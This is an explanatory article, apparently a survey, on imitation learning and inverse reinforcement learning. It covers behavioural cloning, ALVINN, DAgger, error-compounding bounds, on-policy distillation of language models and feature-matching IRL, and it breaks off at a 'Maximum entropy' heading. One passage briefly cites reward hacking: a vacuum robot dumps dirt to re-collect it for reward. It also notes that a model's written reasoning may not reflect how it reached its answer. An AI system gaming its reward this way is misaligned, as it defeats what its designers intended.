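# Imitation learning and inverse reinforcement learning: how AI can learn the way people solve problems

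## What it means to learn from demonstrations

Imitation learning is a family of machine-learning methods in which a computer system learns a task from records of someone doing it. The someone is usually a person and sometimes another program. The system may be a robot arm, a car, a game player or a language model, which is a program that writes by predicting what text comes next. Each record is a demonstration: a sequence of situations, together with the actions that the demonstrator took in them. (Many papers call the demonstrator an "expert". The word flatters. Demonstrators make mistakes, and a good deal of the difficulty comes from that.)

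Two ideas cover most of the field. In behavioural cloning, the system learns to do in each situation what the demonstrator did there. In inverse reinforcement learning, the system estimates what the demonstrator was aiming at, then pursues that aim by whatever actions serve it. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018), a long survey, is organised around this distinction, and the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still uses it.

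Demonstrations are useful in practice because people can do many things they cannot program or even describe. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of grasping a wet cup. Almost anyone can show a robot how firmly to hold it, but few people could write down the right force.

### A maze with four squares

*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) teaches the basic vocabulary with a rabbit in a small maze. Squares A and B form the bottom row, with C above A and D above B. There is a carrot in D and a hazard in C. The rabbit's situation is the square it stands in, and its actions are moves north, south, east or west. A reward function gives +10 for reaching the carrot, −100 for reaching the hazard and 0 for moving from A to B.

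One complete run from start to finish is a trajectory. Santana's rabbit moves at random and its trajectory goes badly: east to B (0), north to D (+10), west to C (−100), then east again. To judge a run as a whole, one adds up the rewards, usually with a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The sum is the return:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, the rabbit's first three moves give a discounted return of 0 + 9 − 81 = −72. If it had stopped at the carrot, its return would have been 9.

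A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. Researchers write the probability of action a in situation s as π(a | s). The random rabbit also has a policy, which gives every direction the same probability. A good policy for this maze puts nearly all the probability on east in A and on north in B.

Together these pieces make up a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of acting step by step. Apart from a starting situation, it consists of:

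- S, the set of possible situations (most papers say "states");
- A, the set of possible actions;
- p(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in situation s leads to situation s′;
- r(s, a), the reward function;
- γ, the discount factor.

In the rabbit's maze every move works, so p is always 0 or 1, but in other problems it can fall in between. In another of Santana's examples, an agent that tries to walk from hard ground to a patch of sand gets there with probability 0.8 and otherwise stays where it was.

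The word "Markov" refers to the assumption that what happens next depends only on the present situation and action. The description of the situation must therefore include anything earlier that still matters. If the carrot is gone when the rabbit returns to D on its fourth move, the square alone doesn't determine what the rabbit will get there, so the description must also include whether it has already eaten. Real descriptions often leave out relevant information. A robot's camera captures only part of a room, and the person who showed the robot what to do may have seen a different part.

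The value of an action, Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in situation s and following the policy from then on. If the policy is to head for the carrot and stop there, going east from A is worth 9. Going north is worth −91, because the rabbit loses 100 for crossing C and collects the same carrot a move later, discounted to 9.

### Where the goal comes from

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a person writes the reward function. The learner then tries actions and shifts its policy towards those that bring more reward. This suits tasks that come with a score, and Osa and colleagues give Atari games and Go as examples. They contrast these with driving a car and tying a knot, which are easy for a person to demonstrate but hard to score.

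Driving is an example of a task whose reward is hard to write by hand. In *Learning from humans* (The Gradient, 2018), Jordan Alexander imagines an engineer who tries. The engineer has to list everything that matters, such as red lights, sidewalks and pedestrians, and then give each item a weight, which means deciding exactly how much more a pedestrian matters than a stop sign. Abbeel and Ng describe the same difficulty in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004). Drivers want several things at once, and it is hard to state how they trade one off against another.

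Imitation learning does not use the written reward. Suppose someone records ten runs by a rabbit that knows the maze, and all ten go from A to B to D. The records list squares and moves but no rewards, because an observer can't see the +10 for reaching the carrot. They don't contain the policy either. Osa and colleagues stress that the learner normally has to estimate the policy from the trajectories it produced. Ten runs are too few to determine the policy precisely, since a rabbit that goes north from A one time in ten would still go east in all ten runs about a third of the time.

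Behavioural cloning learns from these records to go east in A and north in B, but it learns nothing about what to do in C, because no run went there.

Inverse reinforcement learning uses the same ten runs to infer a goal that would make them sensible. D looks worth reaching, since every run ends there. The route through C is just as short, yet the rabbit never took it, which suggests that something is wrong with C. If each trained system is then placed in C, the one with an inferred goal moves east to the carrot, while the clone has no example to follow. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* describes the inverse approach as the more generalisable of the two because of advantages like this.

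But the learner has to guess the goal. A rabbit that didn't fear C, and just had a habit of setting off east, would leave the same ten records. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, define the problem as extracting a reward function "given observed, optimal behavior", which assumes that the demonstrator chose well. If it didn't, the reward that best explains its choices may be the wrong one.

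As a rule of thumb, Osa and colleagues suggest choosing whichever of the two methods describes the behaviour more compactly. For many skills, a direct rule from situation to action is short enough. When the demonstrator plans far ahead, stating the goal may take much less space than listing all the moves that follow from it.

Demonstrations and written rewards can be used together. Even where a score exists, a learner that starts from nothing must find good actions by trial and error before any reward can reinforce them, which can be expensive. A helicopter that begins by trying controls at random will almost certainly crash on its first flight. So engineers often train a policy on demonstrations first, then improve it by reinforcement learning. AlphaGo, which beat a human master at Go, began this way, with a neural network trained on human play. Inverse reinforcement learning also needs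 ordinary reinforcement learning, or some other planning method, to find a policy that scores well on the reward function it has learned.

### From squares to sentences

The same vocabulary describes a person working a problem on paper and a language model writing out a solution. The correspondence is imperfect, but close enough that results about robots and driving are relevant to language models too.

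| Term | Rabbit in the maze | Written solution to a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Situation | The square it stands in | The problem and everything written so far |
| Action | A move in one direction | The next word or line |
| Policy | The chance of each move in each square | The chance of each continuation, given the text so far |
| Trajectory | One run through the maze | One solution from first line to last |
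| Reward function | +10 for the carrot, −100 for the hazard | For example, 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise |

Supervised fine-tuning further trains a language model to predict example texts. When those texts are demonstrations, this is behavioural cloning. A model trained on worked solutions learns to write, at each point, what the person who wrote the solution put next.

### Answer, steps and thinking

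An observer can see everything that happens in a maze run, but much of the work of solving a problem is hidden, and a record may include more or less of it. One example is a school problem from GSM8K, a collection of 8,500 arithmetic problems with human-written solutions that *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced to test language models. In a week, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies each, and sixteen people share them equally. How many does each person eat?

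The final answer is 6. A record might hold that number and nothing else.

A reasoning trace is the series of written or recorded steps between a problem and its answer. In the GSM8K solution, the visible steps are the lines of working: multiplying 4 by 2 to get 8 dozen, multiplying 12 by 8 to get 96 cookies, and dividing 96 by 16 to get 6.

The written solution also leaves out the thinking that chose those steps, such as why the writer turned the dozens into single cookies before sharing them out. Eight dozen among sixteen people is half a dozen each, so a solver who notices this never needs the number 96. The writer may have noticed this and judged the longer route clearer, or may not have noticed it at all. The problem also mentions a week, which has no bearing on the answer. Any solver has to decide to ignore it, but the written solution doesn't record that decision. Cobbe and colleagues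 had told their writers to explain their work as much as possible, so these omissions are not a result of careless record-keeping.

A single written step can also leave out the thinking behind it. *When is working memory important for arithmetic* lists three ways to solve 5 + 7. A person can recall the answer, split the sum into 5 + 5 = 10 and 10 + 2 = 12, or count on seven from five. All three may appear on paper as "5 + 7 = 12", but they are different procedures, and a learner that picked up one would not automatically know the others.

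Nobody observes this third level directly. Psychologists have worked on the problem for decades, and their best-known tool is the think-aloud method, in which people say whatever passes through their minds as they work. In *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked 640 people to do this while playing the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers by ordinary arithmetic to make 24. The recordings contain much that an answer sheet would leave out. For instance, on problems that only division could solve, 47% of the participants who failed never tried division, as far as the transcripts show.

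But speech is also an incomplete record. Wurgaft and colleagues call reasoning "a process we cannot observe directly", and they warn that people may not voice everything they consider. They had to discard 1,240 of 6,400 attempts because the transcripts contained nothing relevant to the task. Their scheme for turning transcripts into diagrams also had no place for remarks like "There has to be some multiplication here", which guides the search but isn't a move in it. Participants who thought aloud took an average of 125 seconds per problem, compared with 118 for those who weren't told to do so. Thinking aloud did not seem to change which problems people found hard, which is some reassurance that it left the underlying reasoning much as it was.

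What people report about their thinking can also be false. Under the coding rule in *The influence of home environmental factors on kindergarten children's addition strategy use*, if a child counts on their fingers but then says they just knew the answer, the researchers go by what the experimenter saw. In *Children's Strategy Choices on Complex Subtraction Problems*, two judges sorted children's accounts of their own methods and agreed on 97% of the problems. That high agreement concerns what the children said, and doesn't establish whether a child who described counting 24, 23, 22, 21 had really counted.

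A transcript of someone thinking aloud therefore counts as visible steps. It records far more of the steps than a tidy solution does and is better evidence about the thinking, but we still have to infer the thinking itself. The same caution applies to the reasoning a language model writes before its answer, which may or may not reflect the computation that produced the answer.

People want machines to learn the steps, and if possible the thinking, partly because results are often hard to check. Bad medical advice or a flawed twenty-year plan may not be as easy to catch as a wrong sum. A machine can also score well on a measure of success without doing what people intended. A vacuum robot rewarded for each bit of dirt it picks up does best by dumping the dirt out and picking it up again. Even when an answer can be checked, flawed reasoning can produce the right one, as Cobbe and colleagues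 noted of some of their models' solutions. These concerns motivate process supervision, which trains a system by demonstrating, judging or rewarding the steps of a solution, whereas outcome supervision trains it on the final result alone.

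## Behavioural cloning: copying what people do

Behavioural cloning treats imitation as prediction. The learner adjusts its policy to give high probability to the actions that people took in recorded situations, much as a spam filter learns from emails that people have already sorted. The demonstrator does nothing further after the recordings are made.

Training reduces the sum, over every recorded pair, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy gives to the demonstrated action:

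L(π) = − Σ log π(a | s)

This is the log loss. It is zero for a policy that gives probability 1 to every recorded action. A recorded action adds 0.69 to the sum if the policy gives it probability 0.5, and 4.6 if the policy gives it probability 0.01, so confident mistakes raise the loss much more than uncertain ones.

Suppose that nine of ten rabbits went east from square A and one went north. If p is the policy's probability of going east, square A contributes −(9 log p + log(1 − p)) to the loss, which is smallest at p = 0.9. The clone therefore makes each choice as often as the rabbits did, including their mistakes. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) points out that this holds whenever the policy is a table with an entry for each situation. The original ten runs add no term for C, so the loss is the same whatever the policy does there.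 A neural network will still produce some action in C, based on what it learned from A and B.

For continuous actions such as steering angles, engineers often minimise the squared distance between the clone's action and the demonstrator's. This is equivalent to minimising log loss if the policy is a bell curve of fixed width centred on the predicted angle.

### ALVINN and the problem of recovery

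Dean Pomerleau's 1988 paper *ALVINN* described a neural network that steered the Navlab, a converted Chevy van at Carnegie Mellon University. The network was tiny by current standards, with 29 units between its inputs and outputs. It took in a 30-by-32 video image and readings from a laser range finder, and output one of 45 steering curvatures, from sharp left to sharp right.

Pomerleau trained this first version on 1,200 computer-generated pictures of roads, not on examples of human driving. He paired each picture with the curvature that would bring the van to the centre of the road seven metres ahead. After half an hour of training, it could steer the van along a 400-metre path through campus woodland at half a metre per second. His colleagues had needed many months to reach similar performance with hand-built software.

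Pomerleau wanted to train on a real driver instead, but he foresaw that a network trained only on accurate driving would not learn how to get back to the centre of the road after a mistake.

By 1991 Pomerleau had a version of his driving network that learned from a person at the wheel in about five minutes. A good driver keeps to the middle, so the training data didn't show how the road looks from half a metre too far left, or how to steer back. The network's own small errors would put the van in such positions once it was driving. In *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau describes software that made 14 shifted copies of each camera image, seven to each side in steps of a quarter of a metre, and corrected the driver's steering direction to suit each new position. Each original image therefore provided 15 training examples, including 14 of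 recoveries that nobody had performed.

He also kept a pool of 200 road scenes and replaced only 15 at a time, because a long straight stretch would otherwise make the network lose its ability to take bends. Five of the 15 scenes to be replaced were chosen at random, which stopped the pool from filling up with scenes in which the driver had steered wrongly. ALVINN went on to drive on a dirt road, a bicycle path and a two-lane highway, at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed.

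The image-shifting worked because road geometry is simple enough for a programmer to calculate what the camera would have seen from a different position and how a driver should respond. Few tasks allow this kind of calculation. Nobody knows how to do the equivalent for a half-written proof, for example.

### Worked solutions as demonstrations

Supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions uses the same loss, with tokens (words or pieces of words) as the actions. *Trajectory Learnability for Offline On-Policy Distillation with Imperfect Teachers* (2026) writes the situation at step t as sₜ = (x, a₁ … aₜ₋₁), where x is the problem and the rest is the text so far. The loss becomes

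L(π) = − Σ log π(aₜ | x, a₁ … aₜ₋₁)

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, note that ordinary language modelling rests on it too.

Suppose the writer of a solution to the cookie problem has put "12 × 8 =" and the next token is 96. This position adds about 0.1 to the loss if the model gives 96 a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 if the probability is 0.1. Training raises the probability of the writer's token here and at every other position, whether that token is a number or the word "the". The procedure is the same whether the solutions come from people or from another model.

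The "world" in this case is trivial, because writing a token only adds it to the page. But the gap that worried Pomerleau is still there. During fine-tuning, the model always predicts the next token after the writer's text. When it solves a problem alone, it continues from its own text, including any errors. If it writes 86 instead of 96, it must continue from a line that never appeared in the worked solutions.

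### How errors compound

Suppose a clone has a 1% chance of choosing the wrong action at each step of a 100-step task. The chance that it makes at least one error is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. How much an error matters depends on what happens after it.

If the clone recovers at once, each error spoils one step, and the average is 100 × 0.01 = 1 bad step per run. If it is lost for good after its first error, every later step is spoiled too. The first error falls on step t with probability 0.01 × 0.99ᵗ⁻¹ and ruins the remaining 101 − t steps, counting the error itself. The expected number of steps off course is therefore

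100 × 0.01 + 99 × 0.01 × 0.99 + 98 × 0.01 × 0.99² + … ≈ 37

Both clones make errors at the same rate, yet one spends 37 times as long off course as the other. The gap widens on longer tasks. Over 200 steps, the clone that recovers makes 2 errors on average, while the one that gets lost spends about 114 steps off course. With an error rate of 0.1%, doubling the task from 100 steps to 200 raises the second clone's average time off course from about 4.9 steps to 18.8, nearly four times as long. When errors are rare, its time off course grows roughly with the square of the task's length.

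Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, turned this into a general theorem. Let each of T steps cost between 0 and 1, and let J be a policy's expected total cost. Let ε be the clone's error rate in the situations that the demonstrator reaches. Then

J(clone) ≤ J(demonstrator) + T²ε

The chance that the clone departs from the demonstrator within T steps is at most Tε. After a departure, it can lose at most 1 per step, or T in total. Multiplying the chance of a departure by this maximum loss gives a bound of T²ε.

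This is an upper bound, and often a high one. With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, it allows an extra cost of 100, which guarantees nothing because no run can cost more than that. But *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites examples where the cost does grow with T², so no formula in T and ε alone can do fundamentally better. The theorem takes ε as given and doesn't address how ε changes with more demonstrations or longer ones, which is the source of a good part of the later disagreement.

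### DAgger: asking about the learner's own situations

Pomerleau's shifted images supplied examples of recovery by geometry. DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, gets them by asking the demonstrator. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced it in the same paper, and in its simplest form it runs like this:

1. Record the demonstrator doing the task, and train a policy on the recordings.
2. Let that policy do the task, and record the situations it reaches.
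3. Ask the demonstrator which action they would have taken in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, train a new policy on the whole pool, and go back to step 2.

After several rounds, the engineer keeps the policy that does best in validation. Training is now on-policy, because it covers the situations the learner itself gets into. In early rounds, the demonstrator can also take the controls part of the time, so that a very poor first policy doesn't fill the training data with situations a better one would never reach.

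DAgger also improves the guarantee. If ε is now the error rate in the learner's own situations, the extra cost is at most uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. On a wide road u is small, because a competent driver can soon correct the mistake, so the bound grows only in proportion to T. On a cliff edge, where even a competent driver may be unable to recover, u can be as large as T, and the bound is back to T²ε.

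Ross and colleagues compared plain cloning with DAgger on a kart-racing game whose track floats in space, so a kart can fall off at any point. A person supplied the correct steering, and the learner was a simple linear rule applied to a 25-by-19-pixel image five times a second. Plain cloning did not improve with more laps of data, because the person's laps were nearly all alike. After 15 rounds of DAgger, at one lap per round, the kart no longer fell off at all.

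In a Super Mario game the cloned player kept getting stuck against obstacles. Its demonstrator, a planning program, always jumped from well back, so the recordings didn't include anyone pressed up against a wall. DAgger put those situations in the pool. (The planner could see the game's internal state and the learner could not, which can cause trouble of another kind when the missing information matters.)

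Their last test is close to what a language model does. A program read handwritten words one letter at a time, using its guess at the previous letter to help with the next. Reading each letter separately gave 82% accuracy. Always supplying the correct previous letter during training gave 83.6%, and DAgger, which trained the program with its own guesses at the previous letter, gave 85.5%. The gain is small, perhaps because a wrong letter affects only a small part of the next input.

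DAgger's obvious drawback is that it takes up the demonstrator's time. This matters little when the demonstrator is a planning program, which can label thousands of situations automatically, but a person has to judge repeatedly what they would do in bad situations they would never have got into themselves.

### Does cloning really get worse with length?

For more than a decade, the T² bound was the standard argument for querying the demonstrator. Newer theorems complicate that argument. Their results differ but don't contradict one another, because they make different assumptions. Foster, Block and Misra find conditions under which cloning doesn't deteriorate with length. Rajaraman and colleagues find that querying the demonstrator can't improve on T² in the worst case. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, find that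 errors can grow exponentially.

| Result | Main assumptions | Growth of the loss with T |
|---|---|---|
| Ross and Bagnell | A given error rate per step, in the demonstrator's situations | At most T² |
| Foster and colleagues | The learner can represent the demonstrator exactly, with one rule for all steps; the demonstrator doesn't act at random | None if the total reward is capped; T if every step earns reward |
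| Rajaraman and colleagues | A separate rule for every situation and step; worst-case task | T², with or without querying |
| Simchowitz and colleagues | Continuous actions, unknown dynamics, a narrow range of demonstrations | Exponential, up to a limit |

Foster and colleagues get their result by counting whole runs instead of steps. They use the share of runs in which the clone departs from the demonstrator at any point. The two face identical situations until the first departure, so this share is the same whichever of them is in control. The shift from the demonstrator's situations to the learner's, which caused the earlier problem, therefore doesn't affect the calculation. A run with a departure can lose at most R, the largest total reward a run can earn.

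Log loss happens to be the right tool for keeping that share small. Adding up the logarithms over a run gives the logarithm of the probability of the whole sequence of actions, so minimising the loss selects the policy that makes the recorded runs, taken whole, most likely. With n demonstrations, and with probability at least 1 − δ, the clone's expected reward then falls short of the demonstrator's by no more than

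8R log(2|Π|/δ) / n

where |Π| is the number of policies the learner chooses among. The number of steps doesn't appear. For a million candidate policies, R = 1 and δ = 0.05, about 1,400 demonstrations guarantee a shortfall of at most 0.1, whether each run has 100 steps or 10,000.

In the worked numbers, the error rate stayed at 1% as the task got longer. But if one rule governs every step, a demonstration of 1,000 steps contains ten times as many examples of the rule as one of 100 steps, so the error rate per step should fall as demonstrations get longer.

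The bound depends on these assumptions. Using one rule for all steps is realistic, since language models apply the same network at every token. The cap on total reward suits a solution that is marked right or wrong at the end. If every step earns reward, R grows with T and so does the bound. If demonstrators sometimes act at random, the number of demonstrations needed grows with T² again in the worst case. If no available policy matches the demonstrator exactly, the classic version of cloning, which counts wrong actions, loses reward because of the mismatch, in proportion to R × T. With human demonstrators, the assumption that some available policy matches exactly is the most doubtful, because people act on knowledge that the recording doesn't contain.

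Foster and colleagues had neural networks clone other networks with the same architecture, so that a perfect match was possible. The clones did no worse on longer runs of a simulated walking task and an Atari game, but they did worse on longer strings in a task that required closing brackets in the right order. The researchers' explanation is that longer strings need a more complicated demonstrator, and measurements of the demonstrator networks support this. Long worked solutions are probably more like the bracket task than the walking task, because the hundredth line of a proof seldom just applies the first line's rule again.

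### When asking doesn't help

Rajaraman and colleagues study learners that keep a separate table entry for every situation at every step, so nothing learned in one situation or step carries over to another. Cloning then falls short by an amount on the order of |S|T²/n, where |S| is the number of situations. No learner can improve on this in the worst case, even one that queries the demonstrator throughout n runs of its own.

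The reason is that some situations are too rare to turn up in n runs. When the learner meets one, it has no information about what the demonstrator would do there or where any action leads, and in the worst-case task a wrong guess ruins the rest of the run. A learner with a full model of the environment, which specifies where each action leads, can reduce the growth from T² to T¹·⁵.

This is consistent with DAgger's success at kart racing. DAgger's guarantee contains the factor u, which is as large as T when mistakes can't be repaired. It is also consistent with Foster and colleagues' result, which depends on using the same rule at every step. When every step has its own table, the logarithm of the number of candidate policies grows with T, so their formula also gives T².

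Querying the demonstrator can help for reasons unrelated to the length of the task. Foster and colleagues construct a two-step task in which the demonstrator's first move is random and very complicated, but a simple second move corrects any mistake. A cloner has to learn the complicated first move, while a learner using DAgger can get it wrong and learn the correction instead.

### Steering angles are never exactly right

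Both of those analyses depend on the clone sometimes choosing exactly the demonstrator's action. A clone can match a writer's token exactly, but a steering angle can be very close to the demonstrator's without being equal to it. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of smooth rules, n examples are enough to get within about 1/n of the right action, yet the chance of matching it exactly remains zero. If every inexact match counts as an error, the clone's error rate is 100%, and the T²ε bound guarantees nothing. Rounding the angles to a grid doesn't solve the problem, because the rounding errors can themselves compound.

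A simplified version of their argument shows how bad this can get. Let x be the clone's deviation from the demonstrator's path, and suppose that without correction its size is multiplied by 1.05 at each step. The deviation might stay on the same side of the path or switch sides at every step, and the clone can't learn which from the demonstrations, because the demonstrator never leaves the path. Close to the path, any smooth policy corrects in proportion to the deviation, by kx. The multiplier is then k + 1.05 in the first case and k − 1.05 in the second, and no value of k brings both below 1 in size. Setting k to −1.05 removes the deviation at once in the first case but more than doubles it at every step in the second. With k = 0, a deviation of one millimetre grows to 13 centimetres after 100 steps in either case.

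The system in that example is unstable to begin with. For unstable systems with enough dimensions, Simchowitz and colleagues prove that the loss can grow like 2ᵀ, up to a limit, whatever the learning method. Their main theorem shows that the loss can still grow like 1.05ᵀ in systems that settle down if left alone, when the clone is a smooth, simple policy. The harm comes from copying the demonstrator's reactions, which stabilise the system the demonstrator was in but would destabilise the other system it might have been. In simulation, random controls ended up doing better than every learned policy, and the clone's performance got worse during training even as its prediction error kept falling. The theorem also applies to inverse reinforcement learning, unless the learner can try things out in the environment.

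One remedy is to have the robot carry out several actions in a row before looking again, as robots often do. This interrupted the runaway feedback in the simulations. Another is to use more varied demonstrations. If they spread widely enough around the path, errors don't grow exponentially even with plain cloning. Pomerleau's shifted images can be seen as an easy way to get that spread.

Exponential growth is a worst case. Foster and colleagues saw no deterioration in the walking task, even though it also had continuous controls. Language models choose from a finite list of tokens, so this particular danger doesn't carry over to them directly, but they still face the older problem of continuing from their own mistakes.

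### On-policy distillation: DAgger for language models

Few people would agree to correct thousands of half-finished solutions full of someone else's errors. A stronger language model can do it cheaply. On-policy distillation uses one as the teacher. The student model writes its own solution, and the teacher, without writing anything, reports the probability it would have given to each of the student's tokens. The penalty for a token is

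log π_student(a) − log π_teacher(a)

If the student gave a token probability 0.5 and the teacher would have given it 0.01, the penalty is log 50, or about 3.9. The average penalty over the student's own choices is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of disagreement that is zero when the two models agree completely. It penalises the student for writing tokens the teacher would be unlikely to write, whereas cloning penalises it for giving low probability to what the teacher wrote.

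Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, published in 2025, credits DAgger as an inspiration. Unlike in DAgger, the teacher returns a probability instead of naming the right action, and each round uses new text from the current student instead of a growing pool of examples.

The lab's main experiment began with ordinary cloning, fine-tuning Qwen3-8B-Base, an 8-billion-parameter model, on a larger model's solutions to 400,000 prompts. The fine-tuned model scored 60% on AIME'24, a set of 30 problems from an American school mathematics competition. The lab then switched to on-policy distillation, with the finished Qwen3-8B model as teacher. After about 150 training steps, covering about 77,000 prompts with four attempts at each, the student scored 70%.

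Thinking Machines Lab estimates that more cloning would have needed about 2 million prompts to reach the same score, using 9 to 30 times as much computation. The lab extrapolated this from a trend line, and nobody ran the comparison. The two methods also differ in their teacher and loss, not only in whose situations they train on. The lab also cites firmer evidence, measured by Qwen3's developers. Starting from a cloned model at 55%, they reached 74.4% with on-policy distillation in 1,800 GPU hours, while reinforcement learning reached 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours. *When Teacher Guidance Misleads* (2026) lists MiMo and GLM-5 as other recent models trained partly with on-policy distillation. *Beyond Passive Imitation* (2026) applies the method earlier in training, where the student continues passages of ordinary text for up to 512 tokens.

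In one of the lab's examples, the student model has to say how many ice cubes are left in a frying pan. The answer is none, because they melt, but the student treats the question as pure arithmetic. The teacher model heavily penalises the tokens that begin this wrong line of thought, but gives the wrong final answer almost no penalty, because that answer is what one would expect after the arithmetic. Unlike a DAgger demonstrator, who tells the learner how to recover from a mistake, the teacher only predicts how the text would continue, and a text that has gone wrong often continues wrongly.

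Long solutions make this worse. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) find that the teacher's signal becomes less reliable later in a solution, and that training instability starts at the later tokens and spreads backwards. They also show that a higher-scoring teacher can make a student worse. They took a small model that reinforcement learning had improved and distilled it towards a larger model from the same family that scored slightly higher but hadn't had that training. The student took on the teacher's way of working, but its performance fell back to roughly where it had been before the reinforcement learning, as it also did when the teacher was an earlier version of the student.

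Other work from 2026 questions how much of the benefit comes from imitation. *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?* attributes the gains largely to making the student less likely to produce improbable tokens, which doesn't require useful guidance from a teacher. A teacher-free method based on this idea beat on-policy distillation by almost 17 points on AIME'24 with a small Qwen3 model. Kaur, Ri and colleagues (*Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, 2026) tested a version in which a model acts as its own teacher after seeing the solution. This worsened performance on long reasoning traces across five models that reason at length before answering.

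## Inverse reinforcement learning: inferring what people are aiming at

Cloning, DAgger and on-policy distillation all teach a learner which action to take. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead infers a reward function that explains the demonstrator's actions.

*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces the question of how to infer goals from behaviour to Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether someone watching an optimal controller could recover the function it was minimising. Economists asked similar questions about people's preferences in the 1970s. Ng and Russell set out the machine-learning version in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, intending it both for modelling how people and animals learn and for giving a machine a goal to pursue.

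### A reward that explains everything

In Ng and Russell's version, the learner knows the whole Markov decision process except the reward. It also knows the demonstrator's policy or has trajectories from which to estimate it. Its task is to find a reward function that makes this policy optimal.

Suppose that the reward depends only on the situation, and let V(s) be the expected return from situation s if the demonstrator carries on as usual. The demonstrator's action a* is a best action in s when, for every other action a,

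Σ p(s′ | s, a*) V(s′) ≥ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

where the sums run over the possible next situations s′. Oh, in the lecture *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derives this in a few lines. The reward for being in s is the same whatever the demonstrator does next, so it cancels, and only the value of the next situation matters.

If the reward is zero everywhere, every V is zero and the condition becomes 0 ≥ 0, which is true for every action in every situation. A reward of 1 everywhere also satisfies the condition. With γ = 0.9, every situation is then worth 10, and the condition becomes 10 ≥ 10. Under either reward, the demonstrator doesn't care what happens, so whatever it does is optimal.

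This makes the problem ill-posed, meaning the data don't determine a single answer, and collecting more data doesn't fix this. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows that no sequence of experiments can rule out the zero reward, because an indifferent agent may happen to behave exactly like one with a goal.

Ng and Russell address this by choosing the reward that makes the demonstrator's policy most clearly better than the alternatives. A zero reward makes every policy equally good, so they would choose one that puts a carrot in square D instead. This works best when the demonstrator is optimal. If it sometimes takes a worse route, trivial rewards may be the only ones that make its behaviour optimal.

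### Matching features

Four years later, Abbeel and Ng found a way to imitate a demonstrator well without determining which reward is right. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, they describe each situation by a list of features φ(s), such as which lane a car is in and whether it has just hit another car. They assume the demonstrator's reward is a weighted sum of these features, w·φ(s), with unknown weights w.

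For any policy π, let μ(π) be the expected discounted total of each feature:

μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …]

Since the reward is a weighted sum of features, the expected return is the same weighted sum of their expected totals, w·μ(π). Suppose a driver's totals are 60 for the right lane, 20 for the middle lane and 0 for collisions. The driver's return is 60 times the right-lane weight plus 20 times the middle-lane weight. A learner with the same three totals earns the same return, whatever the weights are. It therefore does as well as the driver by the driver's own standard, even if it has the wrong weight for collisions or no estimate of that weight at all.

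An approximate match gives an approximate guarantee. If the learner's totals lie within a distance ε of the demonstrator's, and the list of weights has length at most 1, their returns differ by at most ε. Abbeel and Ng get that close as follows:

1. Start with any policy and compute its feature totals.
2. Find the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the largest margin.
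3. If that margin is ε or less, stop.
4. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, add it to the list, and go back to step 2.

When the procedure stops, every possible set of weights has at least one policy on the list that scores no more than ε below the demonstrator. This includes the true weights, so at least one policy is good enough, but the procedure doesn't identify which one. A person can inspect the list and choose, or the program can pick a policy at random at the start of each run, with probabilities that bring the average totals close to the demonstrator's.

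The weights themselves come with no guarantee. Abbeel and Ng tested the method in a highway simulator, where one of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles. The "nice" style avoided collisions and preferred the right lane to the middle, and the middle to the left. The "nasty" style hit as many cars as possible, and the "middle lane" style stayed in its lane and ignored other traffic. The learner reproduced all five styles recognisably. Some of its results were:

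| Style | Feature | Share of time, demonstrator | Share of time, learner | Learned weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice | Collision | 0.000 | 0.000 | −0.077 |
| Nice | Left lane | 0.133 | 0.090 | 0.0077 |
| Nice | Middle lane | 0.203 | 0.229 | 0.0078 |
| Nasty | Collision | 0.117 | 0.133 | 0.234 |
| Middle lane | Collision | 0.060 | 0.054 | 0.0094 |

Most of the weights make sense, but they show almost none of the nice driver's preference for the middle lane over the left. They also imply that the middle-lane driver, who was indifferent to other cars, slightly prefers hitting them.

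Matching a short list of totals also takes little data. In a 128-by-128 grid divided into 64 blocks, some of which carried rewards, the method nearly matched the demonstrator's performance after a few trajectories. Methods that copied actions needed far more. The number of trajectories their theorem requires depends on the number of features but not on the number of squares in the grid.

The guarantee covers only what the features describe. If a driver gives cyclists plenty of room but no feature involves cyclists, a learner can match the driver's totals for every lane and collision feature while driving far too close to cyclists. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) criticise the whole approach because it fails to imitate behaviour that no weighted sum of the chosen features explains well.

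### Maximum entropy

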